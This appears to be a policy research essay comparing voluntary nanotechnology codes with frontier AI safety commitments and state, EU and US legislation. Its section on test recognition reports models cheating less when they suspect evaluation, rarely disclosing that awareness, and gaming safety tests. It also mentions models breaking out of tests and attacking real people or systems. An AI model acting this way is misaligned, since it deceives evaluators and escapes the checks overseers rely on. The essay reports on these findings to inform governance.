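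OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Companies that already follow a practice may benefit from a law that requires their competitors to follow it too. OpenAI may also have expected tougher legislation after such an embarrassing incident and wanted to help shape it.

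### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, borrows from California's SB 53 and the practice behind it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it to follow SB 53 more closely, and the amended version has no such ban.

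New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and read their frameworks. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier AI, which also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

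### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice is harder to classify because the binding law came first. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It also called for a code of practice to explain how companies could meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code with input from developers, campaign groups and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

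The code therefore can't have been a step towards those duties, which legislators had already written. Company frameworks do seem to have been a step towards the code. A signatory must write a framework that defines levels of risk, decides in advance which risks are acceptable, and says what the company will do as a model approaches the next level. This structure closely follows the one that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had developed for themselves. But a signatory must also send its framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

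A company that stays out of the Seoul commitments has no duties under them, but one that refuses to sign the EU code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it must convince the Commission by some other route that its models comply, and can expect more questions. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in its own way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

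The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so it can still investigate a company that has signed the code if the company's model is unsafe. When it sets a fine, it must take into account any promises the company made under the code. The code is voluntary in that these companies may write their own instead, but they will have to defend their version.

The possible fines are also much larger than California's. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months is too short to tell how strictly the Commission will use this power.

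The Act still allows the Commission to approve the code so that it has general validity throughout the EU, and the European standards that eventually replace the code may reuse parts of it. The incident rules would be good ones to keep. Signatories must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. California's definition did not cover this kind of incident.

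### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

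The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI began its pilot of on-site assessors only in November, and most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Congress could therefore learn from the pilot before then, if OpenAI and the assessors publish enough about how it went.

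## Whether voluntary rules postpone binding ones

Congress could learn from OpenAI's pilot, but it could also use the pilot as a reason to wait. Critics of voluntary rules often argue that while a scheme is running, officials can say they are already dealing with the problem, and the binding rule arrives later than it should.

A voluntary scheme delays a binding rule only if the rule arrives later than it would have without the scheme. We can look up when the rule arrived, but we can only estimate when it would have arrived otherwise. A gap of several years between a voluntary scheme and a law therefore does not show that the scheme caused a delay, because the law might have taken just as long without it. A scheme can also bring a law forward by making it easier to write or pass.

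A voluntary scheme can delay binding rules, provide a basis for them, do both, or do neither. If officials wait three years to see how a voluntary reporting form works and then copy it into a regulation, the scheme has done both. The Swiss retailers' code seems to have done neither, since there is no sign that any law drew on it or that legislators waited for its results.

### The argument against the Stewardship Program

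Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund sat on the group that advised EPA about a voluntary programme in 2005, but by August 2007 he no longer supported EPA's plan. In *Statement of Richard A. Denison*, Denison (2007) told the agency that he had backed voluntary reporting only as a brief first step. EPA was supposed to write compulsory reporting rules at the same time, which would give companies a reason to volunteer and cover those that did not. EPA had told the advisers in 2005 that it had already started on these rules, but two years later Denison could find no evidence of progress. He urged EPA to go straight to compulsory reporting and said that no voluntary programme should "supplant or delay" it.

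We can set out the complaint as an argument:

1. EPA already had the legal power to make companies report.
2. It held back from using this power because it was planning or running a voluntary programme.
3. The programme gave EPA little that it needed for the later rule.
4. So the programme delayed the rule, and for little benefit.

The first two premises would be enough to show some delay. The third affects whether the delay was worthwhile and how long it lasted, since good information from volunteers could have shortened the drafting.

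### What EPA had the power to do

The first premise is true of reporting. EPA (2007) acknowledged in its estimate of the programme's paperwork that section 8(a) of TSCA let it collect information about chemicals already on the market. EPA proposed its reporting rule in 2015, the year before Congress amended TSCA, so it was not waiting for new powers.

EPA's other powers were weaker. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation*, a response to the 2009 interim report, pointed out that section 8(a) covers only data that companies already have. To demand new tests under section 4, EPA first had to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which was difficult without the test results. NRDC (2005), an environmental group, had warned that a 1991 court decision would make it extraordinarily difficult for EPA to regulate nanomaterials adequately under section 6, which covers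 bans and restrictions.

The programme may therefore have postponed the reporting rule, but we can't blame it for the absence of rules that EPA would have struggled to write anyway.

### How much of the wait came from the programme

There is fairly good evidence that EPA put off the reporting rule until it had seen the programme's results. Its advisers wanted reporting rules alongside the programme. Their September 2005 draft (NPPTAC, 2005) listed possible rules among the measures EPA was developing, and suggested that volunteers should not have to report the same information again under those rules. By 2008, however, EPA was saying that it would consider using its regulatory powers at the time of its two-year report, or earlier if it had enough experience.

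The programme also took much longer than the advisers intended. In *Tired of Waiting*, Denison complained in 2008 that the advisers had recommended a programme lasting about six months, but EPA had spent more than two years preparing one that would run for another two.

But officials' reluctance to regulate could also explain this evidence. Reluctant officials would have preferred a voluntary programme and put off the rule, without the programme causing the delay. The Center for Progressive Reform described EPA in 2009 as waking from eight years of hibernation under the previous president. If that is right, without the programme EPA might have done nothing until 2009.

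EPA did use some of its binding powers in those years. Between January 2005 and its interim report, it received and reviewed more than 50 notices for nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, and it restricted the use of some of those materials. But existing law required companies to send those notices. EPA had to initiate a reporting rule itself, so its review of the notices is weak evidence of its willingness to do that.

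The dates allow a rough upper estimate of the delay, counting from EPA's first public meeting to the final rule.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the voluntary programme | June 2005 to January 2008 | 2 years 7 months |
| Running it until the interim report | January 2008 to January 2009 | 1 year |
| Drafting binding rules | January 2009 to November 2010 | 1 year 10 months |
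| First White House review | November 2010 to October 2014 | 3 years 11 months |
| Second White House review | October 2014 to April 2015 | 6 months |
| Public comments and redrafting | April 2015 to October 2016 | 1 year 6 months |
| Final review and publication | October 2016 to January 2017 | 3 months |

The first two stages took about three years and seven months, or 31% of the total. The programme ran for almost another year after the interim report, but this probably made little difference, because EPA began work on the rule in 2009, according to NRDC's *White House Should Finalize Nano Reporting Rule*. If EPA had begun drafting in June 2005 and each later stage had taken as long as it did, EPA would have published the rule in June 2013.

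The longest stage began after the programme had closed. In November 2010, EPA sent two draft proposals to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. One was the reporting rule, and the other would have required companies to notify EPA at least 90 days before putting certain nanomaterials to a significant new use. Denison (2014) reports in *A hint of movement in the Super Slo-Mo that is nanoregulation* that both drafts then remained at OMB for almost four years. EPA had reportedly also prepared a testing rule but never sent it because the other two were held up.

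Denison blamed some of this on industry, but more on officials whose job was to promote nanotechnology. These officials apparently feared that even a duty to report existing safety data would stigmatise the materials. He called this "the word on the street", so it is second-hand. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House Blocking EPA Rules on Nanomaterials, Advocates Say* gives a similar account, but Denison was also its source. Whoever was responsible, OMB had the drafts and the voluntary programme had ended.

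EPA withdrew both proposals in October 2014 and resubmitted only the reporting rule, according to JD Supra's *EPA Reworks Strategy for Regulation*. The long review therefore seems to have both delayed EPA and led it to drop the other proposal. Denison suspected a deal in which EPA gave up one proposal to get the other moving. The final rule partly made up for the dropped proposal, because it normally requires companies to report new forms of a material before they make them.

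Even then, EPA took over two more years to publish the reporting rule. It extended the comment period in 2015 and received nearly 70 public comments, and many from other parts of the government, according to Arnold & Porter's *TSCA Nanoscale Rule May Turn Out to Be a Big Deal* (2016).

So the second premise is probably true for part of the period before 2009, but it can't explain most of the wait. The 2013 estimate also assumes that the White House would have treated an earlier draft the same way. EPA could have sent one in 2007, under a different president, who might have approved it faster or rejected it.

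### Whether the wait was useful

The third premise is too strong, because EPA reused the programme's form and some of its data in the 2017 rule. The agency also said in its interim report that it had learned from the programme about ways to structure any regulatory requirements, and that the programme had advanced its knowledge enough to take further steps.

But EPA could have learned much of this in other ways. It had adapted the form from one it already used for new chemicals. Companies were also sending it notices about new nanomaterials, and it reviewed more than 160 in about a decade, according to NRDC. The programme may have saved some drafting time, but EPA still took 22 months after the interim report to produce its proposals. It is hard to believe the drafting would have taken three years longer without the volunteers' help.

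Malloy offers a better defence of the programme. Extending formal regulation to a new area takes money and political support, and he thinks regulators may have to show first that a voluntary approach was unproductive. If so, the programme's failure was useful to EPA, which cited the low response when it proposed the rule. OMB held up the drafts for years even with this evidence, and EPA might have done no better without it. In that case, an attempt to regulate in 2005 could have failed, and the programme may have caused little or no delay.

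This defence justifies a short trial much better than it justifies what EPA did. The British scheme had attracted only nine submissions in its first nine months, and Denison told EPA in 2007 that a voluntary survey in Denmark had produced too little information to be worth publishing. So before EPA launched its own programme, it had evidence that companies were unlikely to volunteer. If it had followed its advisers' timetable, it could have found out by the end of 2006 whether American companies would take part, with a draft rule ready in case they did not.

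Malloy (2011), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, warned that hazardous products can become entrenched while regulators pursue research and voluntary initiatives. He gave the examples of two petrol additives, tetraethyl lead and MTBE. He also argued that regulators can act without complete data. They need toxicity and exposure data to set a safe limit for factory air, but not to make companies report what they know or adopt the best existing precautions. This is a good answer to Defra, which had said it lacked the evidence to justify compulsory reporting.

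Responding to Defra's consultation, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) supported the UK reporting scheme provided that it did not delay research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. The scheme asked companies only for data they already held, so it could not answer questions that nobody had studied. The two academies were already disappointed that the scheme would start more than two years after their 2004 report, and that there was still no directed research programme.

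They also asked Defra to make the scheme compulsory "without delay" if participation proved poor, but did not say how few submissions would count as poor. The scheme ended with 13 submissions. No compulsory British register followed, so we have no date from which to measure a delay. A stated minimum, such as 30 submissions in the first year, would at least have made it harder for Defra to take no further action.

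### Whether the AI commitments have held back legislation

The first premise is weaker for AI in the United States, because no agency has powers over frontier models comparable to EPA's over chemicals. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, to require reports from developers. The Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting rule under that law in September 2024, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order the following January. Most stronger measures would need a statute, so the main question is whether legislators held back because companies had made voluntary commitments.

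The White House presented the 2023 AI commitments as interim measures rather than a substitute for law. According to the text, the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When President Biden announced them, he said that AI would require new laws and oversight.

Some companies and governments have since used voluntary arrangements as a reason to avoid or postpone legislation. The clearest American example is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would share knowledge and access with the federal government in return for relief from state regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that year.

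OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August 2025, while California was considering SB 53. In a letter to Governor Newsom, it asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which were voluntary. SB 53 passed the next month without a general exemption of this kind.

The British government also said explicitly, in February 2024, that it would consider legislation only if it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing powers could not deal with the risks. Labour took office that July, having promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The 2024 statement is good evidence that the voluntary measures influenced the previous government's reasoning, but it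 doesn't explain why Labour also waited.

In the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener, who supported the bill, made more use of the voluntary commitments than its opponents did. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle national security risks and that the bill might drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that he was only asking large developers to do what they had already committed to. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The commitments seem to have contributed little to the bill's defeat, and they helped Wiener present it as reasonable.

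The campaign for federal pre-emption, meaning federal action to override state laws, also relied mainly on arguments that did not depend on developers' voluntary commitments. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that the United States might fall behind China.

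Writing for the Carnegie Council in 2021, Marchant answered the charge that soft law causes delay by arguing that it is irresponsible to wait for slow legislation. But he also observed that companies follow soft law partly to avoid formal regulation. This incentive works only if companies expect good behaviour to postpone regulation, so a government may in effect be offering some delay in exchange for compliance. That is a reasonable bargain if companies reduce the danger, as long as the government can tell whether they have and can still legislate if they haven't.

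Newsom signed SB 53 only two years after Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework, and the California legislature modeled the law on such frameworks. The third premise therefore fails for this law. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a different law sooner, but it would have had no established practice to build on.

### Developers who ask for binding rules

Several leading AI developers have asked for legislation, which is odd if they are using voluntary commitments to hold it off. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a law requiring a slowdown.

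Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling for a slowdown in September with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

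Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". He had made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The worry is that established companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. This is a real risk, since a company with thousands of employees can handle government paperwork more easily than a start-up can. But the requirements would fall on frontier developers, including Anthropic, and the waiting period would most set back whichever company was ahead. Legislators could reduce the risk further by exempting small developers, as California did.

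Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic wants a law in order to hamper its rivals, Anthropic still wants the law. His charge is therefore hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic uses voluntary commitments to prevent legislation. The theory could still be true of other companies, or of earlier years. We can't infer from a call for binding rules in 2026 whether the commitments made legislators less eager to act in 2023.

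General calls for regulation also commit a company to very little. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Companies' actions on particular bills, and where they or their leaders send money, are more informative. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political organisation that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing and opposes many state AI laws.

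### Telling delay from coincidence

The best evidence of delay would be a record of officials setting aside a draft rule because a voluntary scheme existed. A lobbyist's letter urging them to do so would show only that someone made the argument. For the Stewardship Program, the record would be in EPA's internal papers from 2005 to 2007. If EPA staff had begun work on reporting rules, the papers might show when they stopped and what reason they gave. For AI, the equivalent would be a bill that was gaining support until companies announced a commitment, and then lost the votes of legislators who cited that commitment.

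Comparisons with other countries can also help us estimate T₀. France had no comparable voluntary reporting scheme, and its compulsory register opened in 2013, less than six years after the start of the national consultation that led to it. This suggests that the United States could have moved faster. Canada also went straight to compulsory reporting, but its officials were preparing their survey by January 2009 and did not issue it until July 2015. Evidently, rules on nanomaterials could take more than six years even when no voluntary programme delayed them.

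The legislatures of California and New York can be compared with Congress in a similar way. Developers had made the same commitments in all three cases, yet the two states passed laws on frontier AI and Congress did not. The commitments alone can't explain that difference. They could still have slowed all three legislatures by a similar amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

President Trump's order of June 2026, which invites developers to submit models for government review before release, could provide better evidence. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory. If members of Congress who were undecided about the bill vote against it and say the voluntary reviews are enough, the order will have delayed a binding rule. If they instead cite competition with China or the cost to companies, as opponents of state laws have done, there would be little reason to blame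 the voluntary scheme.

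## Where the comparison between nanomaterials and AI fails

France and Canada are fair comparisons for the United States because all three countries were regulating the same materials. Comparing nanomaterials with AI is riskier, because the technologies themselves differ. The comparison depends on an argument by analogy:

1. The voluntary rules for nanomaterials were weak. Few companies joined the reporting schemes, those that did sent little evidence about hazards, and hardly anyone checked.
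2. Certain features of the industry and its rules caused this weakness.
3. AI developers and their commitments share those features.
4. So we should expect the AI commitments to be weak in the same way.

Most differences between nanomaterials and AI are irrelevant, because a difference undermines a lesson only if it affects the cause of the original weakness. Nanotubes are solid and AI models are software, but a manager in either industry may not want to pay for research that could bring bad news. Start-ups stayed out of the Stewardship Program partly because reporting cost too much, so the lesson about low participation may not apply to an industry of very rich companies. But their wealth would not fix promises that are too vague for anyone to check.

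The comparison can also be too optimistic, because voluntary rules for AI may work less well than the nanotechnology codes did if they face problems that those codes did not.

| Difference | Cause of weakness it touches | Are voluntary rules more likely to work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A few very large developers, compared with hundreds of mostly small firms | Cost of taking part | More likely |
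| No US statute comparable to TSCA | Weak threat of regulation | Less likely in the United States |
| Faster change | Rules and tests that go out of date | Less likely |
| Stronger competition | Cost of keeping a promise | Less likely |
| Larger harm that is harder to reverse | Weak reasons to take care | Slightly more likely, but failure would be much worse |
| Models that can recognise a test | Lack of reliable safety data | Less likely, although data are easier to collect |

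### Companies and legal powers

The difference that most favours voluntary commitments in AI is that there are fewer, larger companies. The EPA struggled to find the hundreds of mostly small firms working with nanomaterials, whereas every leading AI developer is well known and can afford a safety team.

Voluntary rules have worked in at least one industry of this kind. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration invites developers of genetically modified foods to send it safety data before they sell a new food. They don't have to, but every company that has brought such a food to the American market has done so.

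The FDA, however, can act against unsafe food once it is on sale, and food companies need to stay on good terms with it. Marchant and colleagues cite two legal scholars who called the procedure "voluntary in name, but virtually compelled in fact". The example therefore shows what a voluntary rule can achieve when there are few companies and a powerful regulator. Frontier AI in the United States also has few companies, but it has no such regulator.

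Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but any particular capability may not stay limited to them for long. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking abilities and found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even if the leading developers all keep a promise to guard a dangerous hacking ability, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability about half a year later.

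Companies are more willing to volunteer if they expect a regulator to compel them if they don't. Most of the companies in the Cardiff interviews felt little of this pressure. In the United States, EPA could at least have applied it under TSCA, but no agency has a comparable statute for frontier AI. American AI developers therefore face even less legal pressure to volunteer than nanomaterials companies did.

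If the commitments failed, the lack of a statute would also mean that a US agency had to ask Congress for new powers before it could replace them with binding rules. In the European Union, the comparison favours AI because the AI Act already binds developers whether or not they sign the code of practice.

### Speed and competition

Rapid change did little to weaken the reporting schemes for nanomaterials, although nanotechnology's reputation for it was one of the usual arguments for soft law. What a company reported in 2008 about a 20-nanometre particle of titanium dioxide was still true of that particle in 2017, when EPA finished its reporting rule.

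Keeping up with the technology is a more serious problem for AI than for nanomaterials. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress in recent months had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging while models were still in development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release and paying more for computing power, while the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

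A developer can at least revise a voluntary rule quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A legislature could not revise statutes at that pace, which is a good argument for preferring voluntary rules. But a developer can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one, so there is reason to expect less from voluntary rules as well as from statutes.

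Competition was weaker in nanotechnology than it is in AI. Governments did compete, and the United States alone has put more than $40 billion into research through its National Nanotechnology Initiative. But few people thought that a foreign lead in products such as stain-resistant clothing would threaten national security.

The nanotechnology codes seldom required a company to hold back a product it could sell. They mostly asked companies to report data, follow good practice or endorse principles, and many companies would not do even that. The codes therefore provide almost no evidence about whether companies will keep a promise when doing so lets a rival get ahead, which is the hardest thing the AI commitments require.

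In September 2026, OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A developer can sincerely believe this and still continue, because slowing down alone might only give the lead to someone else. Nanomaterial makers also had commercial rivals, but they could fill in EPA's form without halting sales while a competitor caught up.

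### The size of the feared harm

The worst realistic fear about nanomaterials was that one would prove as harmful as asbestos. The harm would have built up over years, mostly among workers, and a manufacturer could have stopped selling the material when the first cases appeared. The worst fears about AI include an engineered pandemic and a system that nobody can bring back under control.

Nanomaterial companies had weak reasons to worry about slow harms that would be hard to trace to them. A sudden AI catastrophe would attract far more attention and could harm the developer's own managers, whereas the director of a nanotube company could avoid the dust by staying in the office. AI developers therefore probably have slightly better reasons to keep their promises, although legal liability is a weak deterrent for disasters of this size.

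Frontier AI safety commitments also need to succeed much more often than nanotechnology codes do. A rule that prevents nine out of ten accidents is a great success if each accident would make a few workers ill, but it has failed if the tenth causes a pandemic.

EPA took years to replace its voluntary scheme for nanomaterials with a binding rule, and the wait caused no known catastrophe. Starting with voluntary rules and tightening them after they fail is sensible when harms appear gradually or can be repaired, but not when they are sudden and permanent, because we would learn that the rules had failed only when the catastrophe happened.

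### AI models that recognise tests

International bodies eventually supplied many of the standard test methods that nanomaterials had lacked in 2006. According to Marchant and colleagues, an OECD programme produced data on 11 nanomaterials, and an ISO committee set up in 2005 had published 110 standards by the time they wrote. AI developers can collect data more easily, because they can ask a model thousands of questions in a day without animals or laboratory equipment.

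A nanoparticle may clump in one liquid and not in another, but it does not react to being tested. A toxicologist who reproduces a factory's conditions can therefore expect the particle to behave as it does in the factory. AI testers can no longer expect this of a model, because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, AISI warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The warning was based on *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found some of these properties weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated during 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release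 tests.

The model did not necessarily cheat in 96% of runs, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and carry on as before. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, internal signs linked Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test to a particular choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says very little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

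The evidence on that question is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model. Given a task it could complete by cheating, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

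OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured.

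We can work out how much a test might mislead us. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share t of tests. The testers will observe misbehaviour at the rate

t × a + (1 − t) × b

If a model recognised 80% of tests, peralice's figures of 7% and 34% would give an observed misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%. If the model behaved in real use as it does when it suspects nothing, it would misbehave almost three times as often as it did in the tests. For a particle, a and b are equal, so t doesn't matter. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a can also be larger than b, in which case the model is safer than the tests suggest.

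Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Developers outside the United States face the same difficulty. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

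An AI model can behave better in tests than in use without its developer intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved better in emissions tests than on the road, but because the company's engineers had programmed them to. An independent check on nanomaterials would mainly have protected the public from careless or dishonest companies, whereas a check on an AI model can give the wrong answer even when the developer and the tester are both honest.

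Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including the ability to examine and alter what happens inside a model. Without it, governments and other outsiders may soon struggle to verify safety claims. Developers have good security reasons to hesitate to grant this access, and under a voluntary scheme they can refuse. Testing itself can also be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

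### Maynard and Dudley's favourable reading

The scholars Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation in 2023 that AI developers should imitate nanotechnology, which they say succeeded because it consulted widely and early. The field's leaders had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same reaction. In the United States, the National Nanotechnology Initiative brought together researchers, companies, activists and others, and a 2003 law strengthened the commitment to include them. Maynard and Dudley say this work led to the partnerships, technical standards and international projects that allowed nanotechnology to thrive. They consider AI development much less inclusive, noting that the White House gave priority to meetings with chief executives and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

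Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, so he knows the history well and has some stake in its having gone well. Marchant and colleagues similarly call nanotechnology "hugely successful" at involving a wide range of people, but admit that its voluntary programmes were disappointing. They cite Maynard for much of this, so their judgment is not independent of his.

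Both judgments could be right. Maynard and Dudley measure success by whether the technology flourished and kept the public's trust, while the critics of the codes measure it by whether companies reported what they knew and took more care. An industry can flourish under weak rules, perhaps more easily than under strict ones.

Defra and EPA both consulted widely before opening their reporting schemes, but this did not make the schemes work. EPA's advisers gave it good advice about writing compulsory rules alongside its scheme, but EPA did not have to follow it.

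It is also unclear how much consultation increased trust. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hilary Sutcliffe writes that the public mostly supported nanotechnology, but companies that had advertised the word "nano" on their packaging removed it for fear of a backlash. Yet compulsory labels on cosmetics in the EU had apparently not affected sales. A Greenpeace campaigner told her that people had probably lost ten years arguing about nanotechnology as a whole when they should have been working out which materials were dangerous.

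Consulting a broader range of people might still improve the AI commitments. Governments and companies agreed on the Seoul text, and outsiders might have pressed for wording that let them check compliance. But the nanotechnology record gives little reason to expect consultation to make a company keep a promise that has become expensive.

### What the absence of a disaster shows

A defender of the codes might reply that nothing terrible happened. Marchant and colleagues find no evidence of a new wave of lung disease among people who make nanomaterials, and conclude that the early warnings exaggerated the risks. There has been plenty of opportunity for harm. *NNI at 20 years* cites an estimate that products depending on nanotechnology earned about $3 trillion worldwide in 2020, though that figure presumably includes electronics, whose users don't breathe in any particles.

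This is good evidence that most nanomaterials are not acutely dangerous, but weaker evidence about diseases that develop slowly. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. In a 2008 pilot study, carbon nanotubes had asbestos-like effects in the abdomens of mice. If nanotubes can cause mesothelioma in people, a worker who inhaled them in 2008 might not become ill until the 2040s.

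Even a complete absence of harm would say little about the codes. Let r be the probability that, without any effective codes, nanomaterials would have caused a disaster that we would have noticed by now. Suppose that effective codes would certainly have prevented it, and that we start with a 50% belief that the codes were effective. After seeing no disaster, our belief should be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r))

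If r is 90%, the belief rises to 91%, because something very likely to happen did not happen. If r is 10%, it rises only to 53%, so anyone who thinks the risks were exaggerated can't give the codes much credit for averting them. To infer that the codes worked, we need separate evidence that the materials would have done serious damage without them.

The low participation rate further weakens the inference that voluntary reporting kept people safe. The roughly 90% of nanomaterials that volunteers did not report to EPA have not caused a known disaster either. If reporting had prevented harm, we would expect harm from the companies that did not take part. Companies' own precautions and EPA's restrictions on new chemicals may also have helped.

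Safety frameworks could just as easily get too much credit for the absence of an AI-assisted pandemic. They may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. We know more about hacking, because models have already broken out of tests and attacked real systems. Those attacks show that the danger was real and that existing safeguards did not always stop it.

### Guidelines for machines that nobody built

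The closest nanotechnology equivalent to a safety framework covered molecular machines that did not exist, rather than powders. Some researchers hoped to build machines that could assemble products atom by atom, but worried that the machines might copy themselves without limit. In the most extreme scenario, called "grey goo", they would turn everything on Earth into more machines. In February 1999, Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, and about a dozen others met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for the technology.

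The Foresight Institute published a revised draft of these guidelines in June 2000. Their central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, the drafters suggested that a machine could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, receive its instructions by broadcast, or stop working on a fixed date. If a machine carried its own blueprint, its designers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it.

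The drafters also suggested that insurers could offer discounts to developers that certified their compliance, and that only developers that accepted the guidelines would get access to the most advanced equipment. They did not endorse a treaty, arguing that even a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, and that strict rules might put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage. In 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about careless rivals when it withdrew its promise to pause.

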